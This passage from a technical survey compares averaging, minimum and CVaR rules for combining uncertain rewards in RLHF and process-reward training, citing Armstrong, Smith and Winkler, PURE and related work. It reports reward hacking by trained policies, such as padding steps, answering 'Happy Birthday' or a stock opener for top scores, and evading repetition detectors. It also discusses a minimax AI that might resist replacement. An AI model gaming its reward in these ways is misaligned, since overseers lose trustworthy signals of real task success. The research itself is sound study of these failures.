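The first step uses pessimism, and the second holds because π_out is the best policy under R⁻. The shortfall depends only on how far R⁻ underestimates the reward of the responses that π gives, so the data need to cover one good policy well. Without pessimism, the shortfall also includes overestimates of the reward of the responses that π_out gives. Optimisation tends to select responses whose reward is overestimated, so a guarantee then needs data that cover every policy.

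*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* obtains a guarantee of the first kind with an ensemble of policies. In direct preference optimisation, each policy implies a reward, λ · log(π/π_ref), where λ is the KL penalty. The method splits the comparisons into equal, non-overlapping subsets and trains one policy on each. It adjusts each policy's implied reward by subtracting that policy's average for the same prompt on the other subsets, then takes the minimum across policies for each response.

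The policy that maximises this minimum, less the KL penalty, gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest that any member gives it, apart from the adjustment for the baseline. Suppose one member gives three responses probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and another gives them 50%, 5% and 45%. The lowest values are 50%, 5% and 20%, which add up to 75%. After rescaling, the second response, on which the members disagree most in relative terms, has a probability of 6.7%. Averaging the two members' probabilities would give it 17.5%.

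Rejection sampling avoids having to add up these minima over every possible response, which would be infeasible. The system draws a response from one member and accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any member assigns to that response, divided by the probability assigned by the member it was drawn from. This takes 1.3 draws on average here, but would take 100 if the members agreed so little that the minima added up to 1%. The paper also offers a faster approximation that works token by token.

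Earlier pessimistic versions of direct preference optimisation assumed that the designers knew which policy had generated the responses in the data, or had access to a policy that the data covered well. That assumption fails when the responses come from proprietary models whose probabilities are unavailable. The ensemble method does not need this assumption, and in the experiments it improved on ordinary direct preference optimisation for models with 7 to 34 billion parameters.

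The proof covers a finite list of prompts and responses and assumes that annotators' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with the true reward. Splitting the data doesn't remove a bias shared by all of it, such as a preference for long answers. Splitting also leaves each ensemble member with less data, so the best ensemble is the smallest one whose minimum reward is still pessimistic enough.

### The worst-off group of annotators

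MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method for reinforcement learning from human feedback, learns a separate reward model for each group of annotators with similar preferences. It then trains the policy to maximise the lowest expected reward across the groups, minus a KL penalty. Each reward model represents a legitimate set of preferences, so a low score is a real loss to that group, provided that the labels are sound.

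Bad labels can give a group more influence than it should have. Suppose 25% of a group's labels are flipped at random. If its members would prefer one response over another 95% of the time, the labels favour that response only 72.5% of the time. Bradley–Terry training turns these percentages into score differences of 2.94 and 0.97, so the noise shrinks the group's apparent gain to a third of its true size.

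Suppose two groups favour different styles of answer. Each gains 3 points over the reference policy when it gets its favoured style and nothing when it gets the other. Maximising the lowest gain gives each style half of the answers. If noise in the second group's labels shrinks its measured gain to 1 point, the same objective gives its style 75% of the answers. The least favourable weights are then 1/4 for the first group and 3/4 for the second, so the group with the noisier labels gets more weight. Minimax regret errs in the opposite direction and gives the second group's style 25%, because that group appears to lose less when it gets the other style.

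A group with completely random labels can stop training. With enough data, its reward model gives all responses nearly the same score, so no policy improves on the reference for that group. The lowest gain across groups therefore can't exceed 0, and any KL penalty makes the reference policy the best choice. The group doesn't affect minimax regret, because its regret is zero under every policy. If the designers maximise the lowest raw return instead of the lowest gain, the group stops training when the arbitrary constant in its scores is low and has no effect when it is high.

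Reversed labels are more dangerous when minimising the largest regret (minimax regret) than when maximising the lowest gain. Suppose a group's true gain can range from −3 to 1, and a second group has the same preferences but all its labels are reversed. Maximising the lowest gain leaves the true gain at 0, its value before training. Minimax regret moves it to the midpoint of the range, −1, which is worse for both groups than no training. If nine groups had correct labels and one had reversed labels, an equally weighted average of their rewards would still point in the right direction, with 80% of its original strength.

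Rescaling every group's scores to the same variance would undo the shrinkage from partial noise. It would also magnify the small chance differences in a group with random labels until they counted as much as other groups' real preferences. To tell a noisy group from one with weak preferences, designers need evidence from outside the comparisons, such as whether annotators give the same answer when they see the same pair again.

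## Whether to average over possible rewards or guard against the worst

A designer who can give each candidate reward a probability has an alternative to maximising the lowest return, which is to maximise the probability-weighted average. Suppose that one of three rewards is the true one, and that two plans would return the following:

| Plan | R₁ (probability 0.45) | R₂ (0.45) | R₃ (0.10) | Mean | Minimum |
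|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 10 | −20 | 7 | −20 |
| Y | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

X has the higher mean, but Y has the higher minimum. If the third reward has probability p, X averages 10 − 30p, which is more than Y's 3 as long as p is below about 0.23. The minimum doesn't depend on p, so maximising it means choosing Y even if p is one in a billion.

### Armstrong's case for averaging

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong defends the average in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*. He argues that if designers have a good reason to expect a minimum to work better, they can use that reason to improve the average. If a designer distrusts plan X because she thinks −20 understates a disaster, she can enter −200 instead, which lowers X's mean to −11. If she thinks the probability of 0.10 is too low, she can raise it. Either way, she can still trade one outcome against another.

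Armstrong's main example has three groups of variables. The AI knows how many variables in each group truly matter, but not which ones. The true reward is

(sum of the valuable variables) × (1 if every necessary variable is positive, otherwise 0) − (sum of e^(−v) over the dangerous variables v)

Each possible selection of variables gives one candidate reward. Suppose that n variables in a group of N possibly necessary ones are truly necessary, and one of the N turns negative while the rest stay positive. The average loses a share n/N of the group's value. The minimum loses all of it, because that variable is necessary under at least one candidate. In Armstrong's extreme case, only one variable out of 10²⁴ is truly necessary, but the minimum protects all of them as if each were certain to matter.

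The minimum behaves worst when one of these variables is already negative. Suppose that one in 1,000 is truly necessary and that the valuable variables add up to 1,000,000. This situation is worth 999,000 under the average and 0 under the minimum. Suppose also that the AI can cut the total to 1 in exchange for a one-in-a-million chance of making the negative variable positive. That action is worth about 1 under the average and a millionth under the minimum. Since a millionth is more than 0, an AI that uses the minimum takes the action. It would do so however large the total it gives up and however small the chance it gains.

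Armstrong admits the comparison is a little unfair, since he built the average with care and then took a crude minimum over its parts. A better minimum would need candidate rewards that include the trade-offs, and he thinks writing those would amount to building the average. He calls the argument "not fully proven". He also allows that a minimum might be safer in practice if people make mistakes when trying to write down everything they care about.

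The minimax theorem partly supports him, because a maximin policy is also the best policy for an average with the least favourable weights. But in the example, those weights put at least 0.23 on the third reward, and if Y returned 5 instead of 3, that minimum would fall to 0.17. A designer's belief about which reward is true shouldn't change because plan Y returns more.

Neither rule helps if the designers leave out a variable that matters. If every candidate reward depends only on world GDP and human survival, no average or minimum of them gives any weight to happiness. Putting a variable in the wrong group can be nearly as bad, because the AI may sacrifice a necessary variable that it treats as optional. Getting the number of important variables wrong is usually less serious, because it only rescales parts of the average.

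### Conditions for a safe average

Averaging over rewards can favour an extreme policy even when every variable is present. Armstrong had earlier described a robot that moves along a row of squares. One candidate reward gives 1 for each turn on the left square, and the other gives 1 for each turn on the right square. If the robot assigns the first reward a probability of 50.1%, it goes left and stays there forever. Armstrong doesn't regard this as a failure. Walking back and forth wastes turns in the middle, so before anyone knows which reward will turn out more probable, the expected value of both rewards is higher if the robot commits to one side.

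The robot's policy changes if returns diminish. Suppose that the robot discounts later turns and that, after n turns on a square, the next turn there gives a reward of 1/(1 + log n). The reward for staying shrinks towards zero while the reward for visiting the other square stays fixed, so the robot eventually crosses over, and later it crosses back. It visits both squares infinitely often as long as neither of the two probabilities is zero. Armstrong thinks that people fear extreme policies largely because human values have diminishing returns. For example, a world with twice as much friendship and no fun isn't as good as one with both.

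The outcome also depends on how the rewards interact. Suppose a new square scores 0.7 under the left reward and 0.5 under the right one. Its average is 0.60, against 0.501 for the left square, so the robot settles there and scores above zero under both rewards. If the new square scores 1.5 and −0.1 instead, its average is 0.70 and the robot still settles there, but it now scores lower under the right reward than if it had done nothing. The warning sign is a reward that falls below its starting level. The total can hide this, since it is higher in the harmful case (1.4 against 1.2).

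Two further conditions concern the true reward. It must not get an unfairly low probability, which can happen if the inference method favours simple rewards and human values are complicated. It also must not be much harder to increase than the other candidates, or the AI will put its effort into the easier ones. Armstrong suggests rescaling the rewards to solve this second problem. He considers an unfairly low probability the hardest problem to rule out, and neither rescaling nor diminishing returns would fix it.

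### The optimizer's curse and the prior

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the bias from picking the highest of several noisy scores disappears if the decision-maker has the right prior, meaning the right probabilities for the true values before she sees any estimates. With such a prior, this bias is not a reason for pessimism.

Smith and Winkler start with three options that are all worth exactly 0, and give each an estimate with an independent normal error of standard deviation 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so someone who takes it at face value will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. With ten options, the average disappointment is 1.54. It is smaller when the options' true values differ. When neighbouring options differ by 1, it is 0.54, and the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. The 2006 paper gave the disappointment in this case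 as 0.22, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007.

The remedy is to replace each estimate by its posterior mean, the average true value given all the estimates. Let qᵢ be the true value of option i and mᵢ = E[qᵢ | estimates]. The decision-maker picks the option with the highest m, and the estimates alone determine which one that is. So once the estimates are fixed, the choice i* is fixed too, and

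E[qᵢ* − mᵢ* | estimates] = 0

This holds for every set of estimates, and therefore on average, however many options there are. She needs no extra penalty for having searched.

If all the estimates are equally reliable, the correction lowers the winner's expected value but doesn't change the ranking. It can change the choice only when reliability differs. For example, if true rewards have mean 0 and variance 1, a familiar answer that scores 2 with an error variance of 1 has a posterior mean of 2 × 1/(1 + 1) = 1. A strange answer that scores 3 with an error variance of 4 has a posterior mean of only 3 × 1/(1 + 4) = 0.6. Averaging over possible rewards therefore leads a designer who knows both error variances to make the cautious choice, the familiar answer.

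The posterior means are correct only if the designer's assumptions about the true rewards and the errors are correct, and the variances are hard to know. A hierarchical prior partly solves this by using the spread of the scores to estimate the spread of the true rewards, but it relies on the designer knowing how noisy the scores are. Suppose the true rewards have variance 1 and the errors have variance 9, but she believes the error variance is 1. The scores then have variance 10, and she attributes 9 of that to real differences in quality. The best of 100 outputs scores 7.9 on average, so she expects a true reward of 7.1 but gets 0.8. With a fixed prior variance of 1 she would have expected 4.0, so the hierarchical prior has made her error larger.

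Coverage Critic makes this objection in a discussion of which projects to fund, arguing that the Bayesian remedy is often unrealistic when people understand their uncertainty poorly. Reward models have a similar problem on unusual outputs, where ensembles tend to underestimate their own errors. The optimizer's curse therefore makes the average only as good as the designer's model of the errors, but it doesn't by itself favour using the minimum.

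### Landmines and adversaries

A commenter on Armstrong's post *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* objected that his argument fails if someone chooses the errors on purpose. Suppose a vehicle has to cross ground where an opponent has laid a limited number of landmines, some of them duds. The driver can't predict where the mines are, but she knows the opponent wants to destroy the vehicle. The commenter argued that she should plan for the worst probability distribution over mine positions, because that's the one the opponent will have chosen.

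Suppose a driver must take one of three roads, and her opponent has one working mine to place. If she thinks every road is equally risky, she may as well always take the first. An opponent who expects this puts the mine there and wins every time, whereas if she picks a road at random, he wins only a third of the time. Averaging over the worst distribution doesn't give her a reason to randomise, because all three roads look equally good under it, though one could argue in Armstrong's defence that this distribution is itself a prior she can average over.

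An optimiser that searches for high proxy scores is a much weaker opponent than the one a worst-case objective assumes. A fixed reward model's errors exist before the search begins, so the search only selects among them, and a correct posterior already accounts for that. If true rewards and errors both have variance 1, an output that scores 5 has an expected true reward of 2.5, whether it was the first draw or the best of a million. The search also selects for high scores rather than for low true reward, as the worst-case opponent would. When the errors are independent of quality, even very heavy-tailed errors only bring the selected output back to average quality. Planning for the worst possible reward therefore guards against more harm than this kind of search causes, unless the large errors are concentrated among bad outputs.

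Search is like an adversary in that it is good at finding mistakes in the designer's beliefs. Suppose she thinks all errors are normally distributed with variance 1, but one output in 1,000 gets an extra 10 points. This raises the average score by only 0.01, so she would hardly notice it in ordinary samples. But the highest-scoring of 1,024 outputs has one of these errors 64% of the time. When it does, it scores about 10, and she expects a true reward of about 5, but the true reward is about 0.

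She could have avoided this without using a minimum. If she had allowed even a one-in-a-million chance of a 10-point error, she would have judged a score of 10 about 72,000 times more likely to come from such an error than from ordinary luck, and put the true reward near 0. Her estimate of the chance could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 without changing that conclusion. This fits Armstrong's view that an average tolerates rough probabilities much better than omitted possibilities. The reasoning doesn't extend to people who deliberately submit false comparisons, because they can watch how designers combine the scores and adapt, as the opponent in the minefield does.

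### Caution without a single prior

Sometimes a designer can't honestly name one probability for each reward. The standard formal defence of caution in that position is by the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1989. They replace the single prior with a set C of priors, and value an action f by its lowest expected utility over the set:

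J(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)]

Their starting point is a puzzle from Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and urn B holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People who can win $100 by guessing the colour of a ball usually don't mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on urn A. No single probability of drawing black from urn B explains both preferences, because not minding the colour implies a probability of 0.5, which would make a bet on urn B as good as a bet on urn A. Both preferences do fit someone who considers any probability from 0.4 to 0.6 possible and judges each bet by its lowest expected value, which is $40 for either colour from urn B and $50 for urn A.

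Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that a person's preferences follow this rule for some set C if and only if they satisfy a short list of axioms. Most are routine, such as transitivity. Two do the work:

- Certainty-independence: if someone prefers f to g, she still prefers it after mixing both, in the same proportions, with the same sure payoff.
- Uncertainty aversion: if f and g are equally good, a random mixture of them is at least as good as either.

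Ordinary expected utility requires more than certainty-independence, because a preference between two actions must still hold when both are mixed with any other action. Urn B shows why someone might reject this requirement. She values a bet on black and a bet on red at $40 each, but a coin toss between the two wins half the time whatever is in the urn, so she values it at $50, a gain from hedging that the stronger axiom rules out.

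The theorem rebuts the objection that this kind of caution is incoherent, but it doesn't determine how cautious to be, because every closed, convex set of priors satisfies the axioms. A set with one prior gives the ordinary average, and the set of all priors gives the plain minimum. If the designer in the opening example thinks the third reward's probability is between 0.05 and 0.20, plan X is worth at least 4 and she chooses it. If her range goes up to 0.30, X's lowest value is 1 and she chooses Y.

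*Objective and Subjective Rationality*, a later paper, sets a stricter standard for choices that nobody with the same evidence could reject. It calls choosing f over g "objectively rational" only if f does at least as well as g under every prior in the set. With the wider range, X is worth 8.5 at one end and 1 at the other, so neither plan meets this standard when compared with the other. The plan with the higher minimum is then chosen, and the paper calls this choice "subjectively rational".

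### Minimax for an AI with little impact

*Minimax as an approach to reduced impact AI* uses the worst case for a different purpose: to design an AI that makes nothing worse by the standards of any reward in a set. The proposal measures each reward as a gain over shutting down immediately and maximises the lowest gain, so the chosen policy scores at least 0 under every reward in the set. In the opening example, the AI would carry out plan Y, but it would shut down if X were its only plan. If the set contains both a reward and its exact opposite, no policy can raise one without lowering the other, so the AI may never act.

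The guarantee applies to expected values given the information that the designers supply. They can't write down everything they know, so a policy can look harmless to the AI when they can see that it will do damage. The expected value of the status quo is also hard to work out, because it depends on what people would have done otherwise, including whether they would have built a better AI.

An AI that maximizes its worst-case reward can learn about the true reward without a prior. In the post's example, there are two candidate rewards. One outcome gives 5 under the first and 0 under the second, another gives the reverse, and a compromise gives 3 under both. Before choosing, the AI sees a signal that points to the true reward 75% of the time. A policy that follows the signal has an expected reward of 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 under either candidate, so its worst case is better than the compromise's.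 The same is true whenever the signal is right more than 60% of the time. However, this learning conflicts with the safety guarantee. The more information the designers build in at the start, the less any later signal can add, and the AI stops learning.

The post also considers adding a small bonus for a useful task. Suppose the AI lowers some rewards a little while it pursues the task, and then learns that the task was a mistake. It may then do best by raising whichever reward is now lowest, even though its designers wanted it to stop.

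A commenter objected that if one reward in the set is wrong and people later plan to build an AI without it, the first AI has a reason to prevent that. The author replied that the status quo already includes those plans, so the first AI won't make things worse by the later AI's values than they would otherwise have been. The author also noted that this reply fails if the later AI's reward isn't in the set. People would most want to replace the first AI in that case.

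The other objection was that the AI would focus entirely on a reward with a low offset. Setting every reward to 0 at shutdown removes the offset, but the author conceded that the AI might still spend most of its effort on one reward that is much harder to raise than the rest. The commenter suggested a rule that starts close to a sum and approaches the minimum as the AI gains resources.

### Conditional value at risk

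Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, lies between the mean and the minimum. It averages a plan's returns over the worst part of their distribution across the possible rewards, such as the worst 20%. Plan X returns −20 with 10% probability and 10 otherwise, so its worst 20% is half −20 and half 10, and its CVaR is −5. Averaging over the whole distribution gives the mean, 7, and averaging over the worst 10% or less gives the minimum, −20.

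The simplest definition averages every return at or below the 20th percentile. That fails for X. Its 20th percentile is 10, all its returns are at or below 10, and their average is 7. A general formula avoids the problem, with α = 0.8 for a 20% tail:

CVaR = max over σ of (σ − E[max(0, σ − return)]/(1 − α))

For X, the maximum is at σ = 10, where the value is 10 − (0.10 × 30)/0.2 = −5. The percentile itself, called value at risk, is a poor guide here because it would still be 10 even if the third return were −2,000.

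CVaR is also a version of Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. An imaginary opponent can change the designer's probabilities, but cannot raise any reward's probability by more than a factor of 1/(1 − α). With a 20% tail the factor is 5, so the opponent can raise the third reward's probability from 0.10 to 0.50, and X then averages −5. A designer can therefore interpret the size of the tail as how far wrong her probabilities could be. X loses to Y if her probabilities could be wrong by a factor of more than 2.3, which corresponds to a tail smaller than 43%.

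Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, combine CVaR with the mean. Their method, BROIL, maximises

λ · mean + (1 − λ) · CVaR

Plan Y scores 3 for every λ. Plan X scores 7λ − 5(1 − λ) = 12λ − 5, which equals 3 at λ = 2/3. A designer chooses X if λ, the weight on the mean, is above 2/3, and Y if it is below.

In imitation learning, an AI infers a probability distribution over rewards from demonstrations. BROIL samples rewards from such a distribution and finds the best policy by linear programming. Brown and colleagues report that this takes a few hundred seconds on a laptop for problems with thousands of states. They first tried it without demonstrations, on a factory that must decide when to replace parts in ageing machines. Leaving a machine alone is cheap on average but has a small chance of being very expensive, which grows as the machine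 ages. With λ = 1, where only average return counts, the policy never replaces anything. With λ = 0, where only the worst 1% of outcomes count, it sometimes replaces parts in the two middle stages and always replaces them in the last. Values in between gave up a little average return for a large improvement in the worst outcomes.

The second test used a grid of white and red squares. The AI saw one demonstration, which stayed on white and left it unclear how bad red was. With λ = 1, the AI took a shortcut through red squares. With λ = 0, it avoided red completely when it maximised the CVaR of its gain over the demonstrator. When it maximised the CVaR of its raw return, it still cut through one red square, because white squares might carry a penalty too and a long detour crosses many of them. BROIL beat a maximin method and a risk-neutral one on both average return and tail risk. But Brown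 and colleagues measured this over the same sampled rewards that BROIL had optimised, so the test can't show what happens when those rewards are wrong.

Linear programming needs a finite list of states and known rules for how they change. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) removed both requirements in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*. Their method runs the current policy, scores the same episodes under every sampled reward, and finds which rewards make up the tail. It then improves the policy on a weighted sum of its average score over all the rewards and its average over those in the tail. This takes more computation but no extra experience. They report large gains over other imitation methods when the demonstrations leave the reward highly ambiguous.

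Sampling limits how much caution either version can provide. In the factory test, Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 rewards, so the 1% tail contained only 20. A reward with a probability of one in 10,000 would be missing from such a sample 82% of the time and would then have no effect on the policy, whatever the value of λ.

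## Summing or taking the minimum over the steps of a solution

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, such as each line of a calculation, so training can take account of where an answer went wrong. Some estimate whether a step is correct, while others estimate the chance that the solution so far will lead to the right answer. The labels are expensive. PRM800K, the most widely used dataset, took 800,000 human judgements to cover 12,000 problems (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025, *ScalePRM*).

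When reinforcement learning adds the step scores r₁, …, rₙ in the usual way, the return from step t is

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later steps. Training makes a step more likely when its return exceeds a baseline, often the average over other attempts at the same problem.

### Step padding

A sum of positive scores grows with the number of steps, so a policy can raise it by adding steps that contribute nothing. This is called step padding. With γ = 1:

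| Solution | Sum | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five steps at 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ten steps at 0.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Nine steps at 0.5, one false step at −1 | 3.5 | 0.35 | −1 |
| The same, plus ten trivial steps at 0.9 | 12.5 | 0.63 | −1 |

The ten-step solution with a false step has a higher sum than the sound five-step solution. The minimum falls to −1 at the false step, and adding more steps cannot raise it. Adding steps of average quality does not change the mean, but trivial steps with high scores can raise a false solution's mean above a sound one's.

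*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reported this problem in language models, which could earn very high returns by repeating unnecessary steps. It proposed two fixes that still sum the rewards over steps. The first, clipping, gives most steps a reward of 0 and only low-scoring steps a negative reward. Extra steps can then never add reward, but clipping favours stopping early unless a reward for the final answer offsets this. The second fix rewards the difference between adjacent scores, so the intermediate scores cancel in the total.

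Rahman and colleagues observed padding when the reward included an average over steps. Their reward gave 40% of the weight to the fraction of steps marked correct and 60% to the reward model's verdict on the whole solution. The policy solved one problem in 19 steps early in training but took 39 steps later, spreading simple additions over several lines. Under another rule, which divided each step's reward by the number of steps, the policy put its entire solution into a single step.

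### Credit for the worst step

Designers who use a process reward model to choose among finished solutions often rank them by their lowest step score. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue that training should use the same rule. In their method, PURE, the return depends on the position w of the worst step:

Gₜ = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) if t ≤ w, and Gₜ = 0 if t > w

Every step up to the worst one gets the worst score, because the earlier steps led to it. Later steps get 0, because they don't affect the minimum. To avoid rewriting the training code, Cheng and colleagues replace each score with

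rᵢ* = rᵢ · e^(−rᵢ/T)/(e^(−r₁/T) + … + e^(−rₙ/T))

and add the results as usual. Like the soft minimum, this total lies between the lowest score (T near 0) and the mean (large T).

Their example is a wrong solution with three planning steps followed by six calculation steps. Under the sum, the planning steps have returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while the calculation steps all have negative returns, from −0.17 to −1.24. Training on these returns teaches the policy to plan and to avoid calculating. The lowest of the nine scores is −0.70. The reweighted total is −0.14 at T = 1 and −0.66 at T = 0.1, the setting in the main experiments. Both totals are negative, so the whole solution counts as bad.

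### Training with the sum and the minimum

Cheng and colleagues trained a process reward model on PRM800K and used it to train three policies on about 8,000 of the harder problems in the MATH dataset. They compared it with a verifiable reward, which is 1 if the final answer matches the known answer and 0 otherwise. A third version used process scores throughout and verifiable rewards on about 800 problems. These are the average accuracies on five mathematics benchmarks, in percent, with the minimum as the rule for process scores:

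| Policy | Before training | Verifiable only | Process only | Process + 10% verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

With the sum, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25, with or without verifiable rewards. By step 80 the policy's average accuracy was around 30%, lower than before training. With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps. On one of the benchmarks, runs with process scores reached the same accuracy as runs with verifiable rewards alone in about 30% as many steps.

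The table shows the best checkpoint from each run, so it leaves out any later decline. The 53.3% also depends heavily on one benchmark, AMC23, where the mixed reward reached 82.5% and the other two reached 60%. On the remaining four benchmarks, the three versions average between 45.3% and 46.0%.

The comparison doesn't show that a minimum is better than other bounded rules, such as a mean. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy was 42.8% at T = 0.01, 45.6% at T = 0.1 and 42.8% at T = 1. (The scores at T = 0.1 are identical to those of the process-only run above, although the paper labels this test as including verifiable rewards.) At T = 1, the total in the nine-step example is closer to the mean, 0.28, than to the minimum. Training at T = 1 still raised average accuracy by 4.2 points, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from keeping the return bounded.

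### Hacks that survived the minimum

Cheng and colleagues describe three kinds of reward hacking. In the first, the policy planned without solving anything, as expected from the nine-step example. Taking the minimum over the steps removed this kind of hacking.

In the second case, the policy wrote its whole solution as a single step by leaving out blank lines, which the software used to split solutions into steps. It did this because training subtracted a baseline once per step. With a baseline of 0.1 per step, a total reward of 0.5 becomes 0 for a five-step solution and 0.4 for a one-step solution. Changing the baseline fixed this, but taking the minimum over steps did not.

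The third hack appeared in every run that relied on process scores alone, at step 270 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The policy answered with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The process reward model processes a response from left to right, so it gives a harmless opening a high score even when no solution follows. Taking the minimum can't correct this, because deleting steps never lowers the minimum. It therefore encourages the policy to leave steps out, whereas summing positive scores encourages it to add them.

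Verifiable rewards on a tenth of the problems prevented the third hack in the main experiment, since an empty answer is never correct, but they didn't prevent every failure. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the process rewards on Qwen2.5-7B, the policy began to write long, repetitive responses that still ended in the right answer, and training collapsed within five updates. Counting such responses as wrong helped little, because the policy switched to forms of repetition that the detector missed.

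### Later tests

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) presents PURE as a solution to the problems with summing rewards over steps, but later experiments support a weaker claim.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) used PURE's code to train the same three policies with two new process reward models, both built on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. With the one trained on PRM800K's human labels, policy training collapsed in under 50 steps for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and after several hundred for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy. Adding verifiable rewards on 10% of the problems did not reliably stop reward hacking in any of the three policies.

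The other model learned without labels, from the probabilities that the underlying language model gave to "correct" and "incorrect" marks after each step. Training with it finished with no sign of hacking on both Math policies, but not on Qwen2.5-7B. Every run used the minimum, so the difference must come from the reward models. Gadetsky and colleagues can't yet fully explain it. They did not rerun the sum, so their results are evidence about how stable the minimum is, but not about its advantage over the sum.

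Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, used the lowest step score as the reward for a whole solution, without PURE's rule for dividing credit among steps. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy answered every problem with only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This sentence contains no error, so its lowest step score is perfect. The problems were probably too hard for such a small policy to get much reward by solving them, which would make training more likely to favor an empty answer.

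The same model's reward had not risen under a different attack, in which Tiwari and colleagues inserted up to 100 tokens chosen to raise the scores of flawed solutions. They attribute this to taking the minimum over steps, since text that raises one step's score can lower another's. The minimum may therefore protect against inflated step scores while failing to penalize missing steps.

*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) tried phasing out the process reward for a policy that edits videos with software tools. Under a fixed process reward, the policy kept gathering evidence but often stopped before producing a result. Reducing the weight on the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30 limited this problem. The final score on the first three task types was 0.568, about the same as the 0.559 from rewarding outcomes alone.

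### A Bellman equation for the minimum

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms don't wait for a complete sequence of rewards. They learn a value v(s), the return to expect from state s, and update it with the Bellman equation, v(s) = r + γ·v(s′), where s′ is the next state. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, show that a similar equation holds for any rule that can process the rewards one at a time from the end. For the minimum it is

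v(s) = min(r, γ·v(s′)), with v = ∞ after the last step

Suppose four steps score 0.6, 0.5, −0.4 and 0.3, with γ = 1. We compute the values backwards from the last step, which has the value min(0.3, ∞) = 0.3. The third step has min(−0.4, 0.3) = −0.4, and the first two also have −0.4. PURE also gives the first three steps a return of −0.4, but it gives the last step 0, so that step's score of 0.3 has no effect.

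For a maximum, the recursion starts at −∞ and takes the larger number at each step. A mean needs two running numbers, the total and the count, and a division at the end. Tang and colleagues handle variance and the Sharpe ratio (an investment's average return divided by its volatility) in the same way.

When a solution is scored by its minimum over steps, discounting can make longer solutions look worse and late disasters look milder. With γ = 0.9, ten steps that each score 0.5 have a discounted minimum of 0.19, because the last score shrinks the most. A disaster of −1 at the tenth step counts as only −0.39. Setting γ = 1 avoids both effects, but the equation for the value v may then have more than one solution. For example, in a loop that scores 0.5 at every step, any v up to 0.5 satisfies v = min(0.5, v). Tang and colleagues prove that the equation has a unique solution if each update shrinks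 differences between values by a fixed factor, which the minimum does when γ is below 1.

Estimating the minimum is also harder when later rewards are random. Suppose this step's reward is 0.5 and the next is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The minimum is then 0 or 0.5 with equal probability, so its average is 0.25. But an algorithm that stores only average values takes the minimum of 0.5 and the next step's average reward, which is also 0.5, and so overestimates the expected minimum. Tang and colleagues' general version stores the whole distribution, but they leave a full study of its convergence to later work. PURE avoids the issue by computing the minimum on complete sampled solutions.

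In their experiments, taking the minimum produced risk-averse routes on a small grid and steadier paths through simulated wind. In a simulated moon landing, the minimum made the craft descend carefully and avoid sudden thrust, while the maximum led to aggressive thrusting and more risk of a crash. Subtracting the variance from the sum kept the craft in the air until the mission ended, because good and bad landings both produce extreme rewards. On a portfolio task, optimising the Sharpe ratio directly gave a ratio of 1.12, compared with 0.48 for the better of two earlier methods, but the standard deviations across five runs were 0.92 and 0.79, respectively. None of these experiments put errors into the rewards, so they show that the rule changes behaviour but don't test whether it withstands misspecification.

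### What a minimum over steps costs

A minimum discards most of the detail that a process reward model provides. In a 20-step solution, only the lowest score counts, so improving any other step doesn't raise the reward. An error also lowers the return of the correct steps before it. In the nine-step example, the exact minimum gives a return of −0.70 to each of the first seven steps, including five that scored 0.70 or more. The last two steps get a return of 0 regardless of their quality. If the baseline is negative because most attempts contain an error, training makes steps after the worst one more likely even when they are wrong.

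As with a minimum across reward models, one wrongly low score can decide the result, and longer solutions give more chances for such an error. If each correct step independently has a 2% chance of getting a very low score, this happens at least once in 10% of correct five-step solutions, 33% of those with 20 steps and 55% of those with 40. These errors further favour short answers. The actual error rate may be higher than 2%. When Rahman and colleagues labelled 788 steps by hand, their best automatic labels matched the hand labels on 89% of them.

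Rahman and colleagues also tested a method that doesn't combine the step scores into one number. Their reward model judges the whole solution, and the step labels only determine which steps training changes. If a solution's reward is above average, training reinforces only the steps marked correct. If it is below average, training discourages only the steps marked wrong. The method reached 44.0% on three benchmarks, compared with 41.1% for the judgment of the whole solution alone. Without a penalty on the number of steps, however, it also led to padding, because the reward model marked few steps wrong in very long solutions.

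## How the easiest reward takes over a weighted sum of objectives

Step scores all serve one goal, a correct solution. Designers also reward other goals, such as short answers, readable text or fast code. A policy can then raise the total by giving up one goal for another, and a goal with no reward is most at risk.

### A goal that no reward covers

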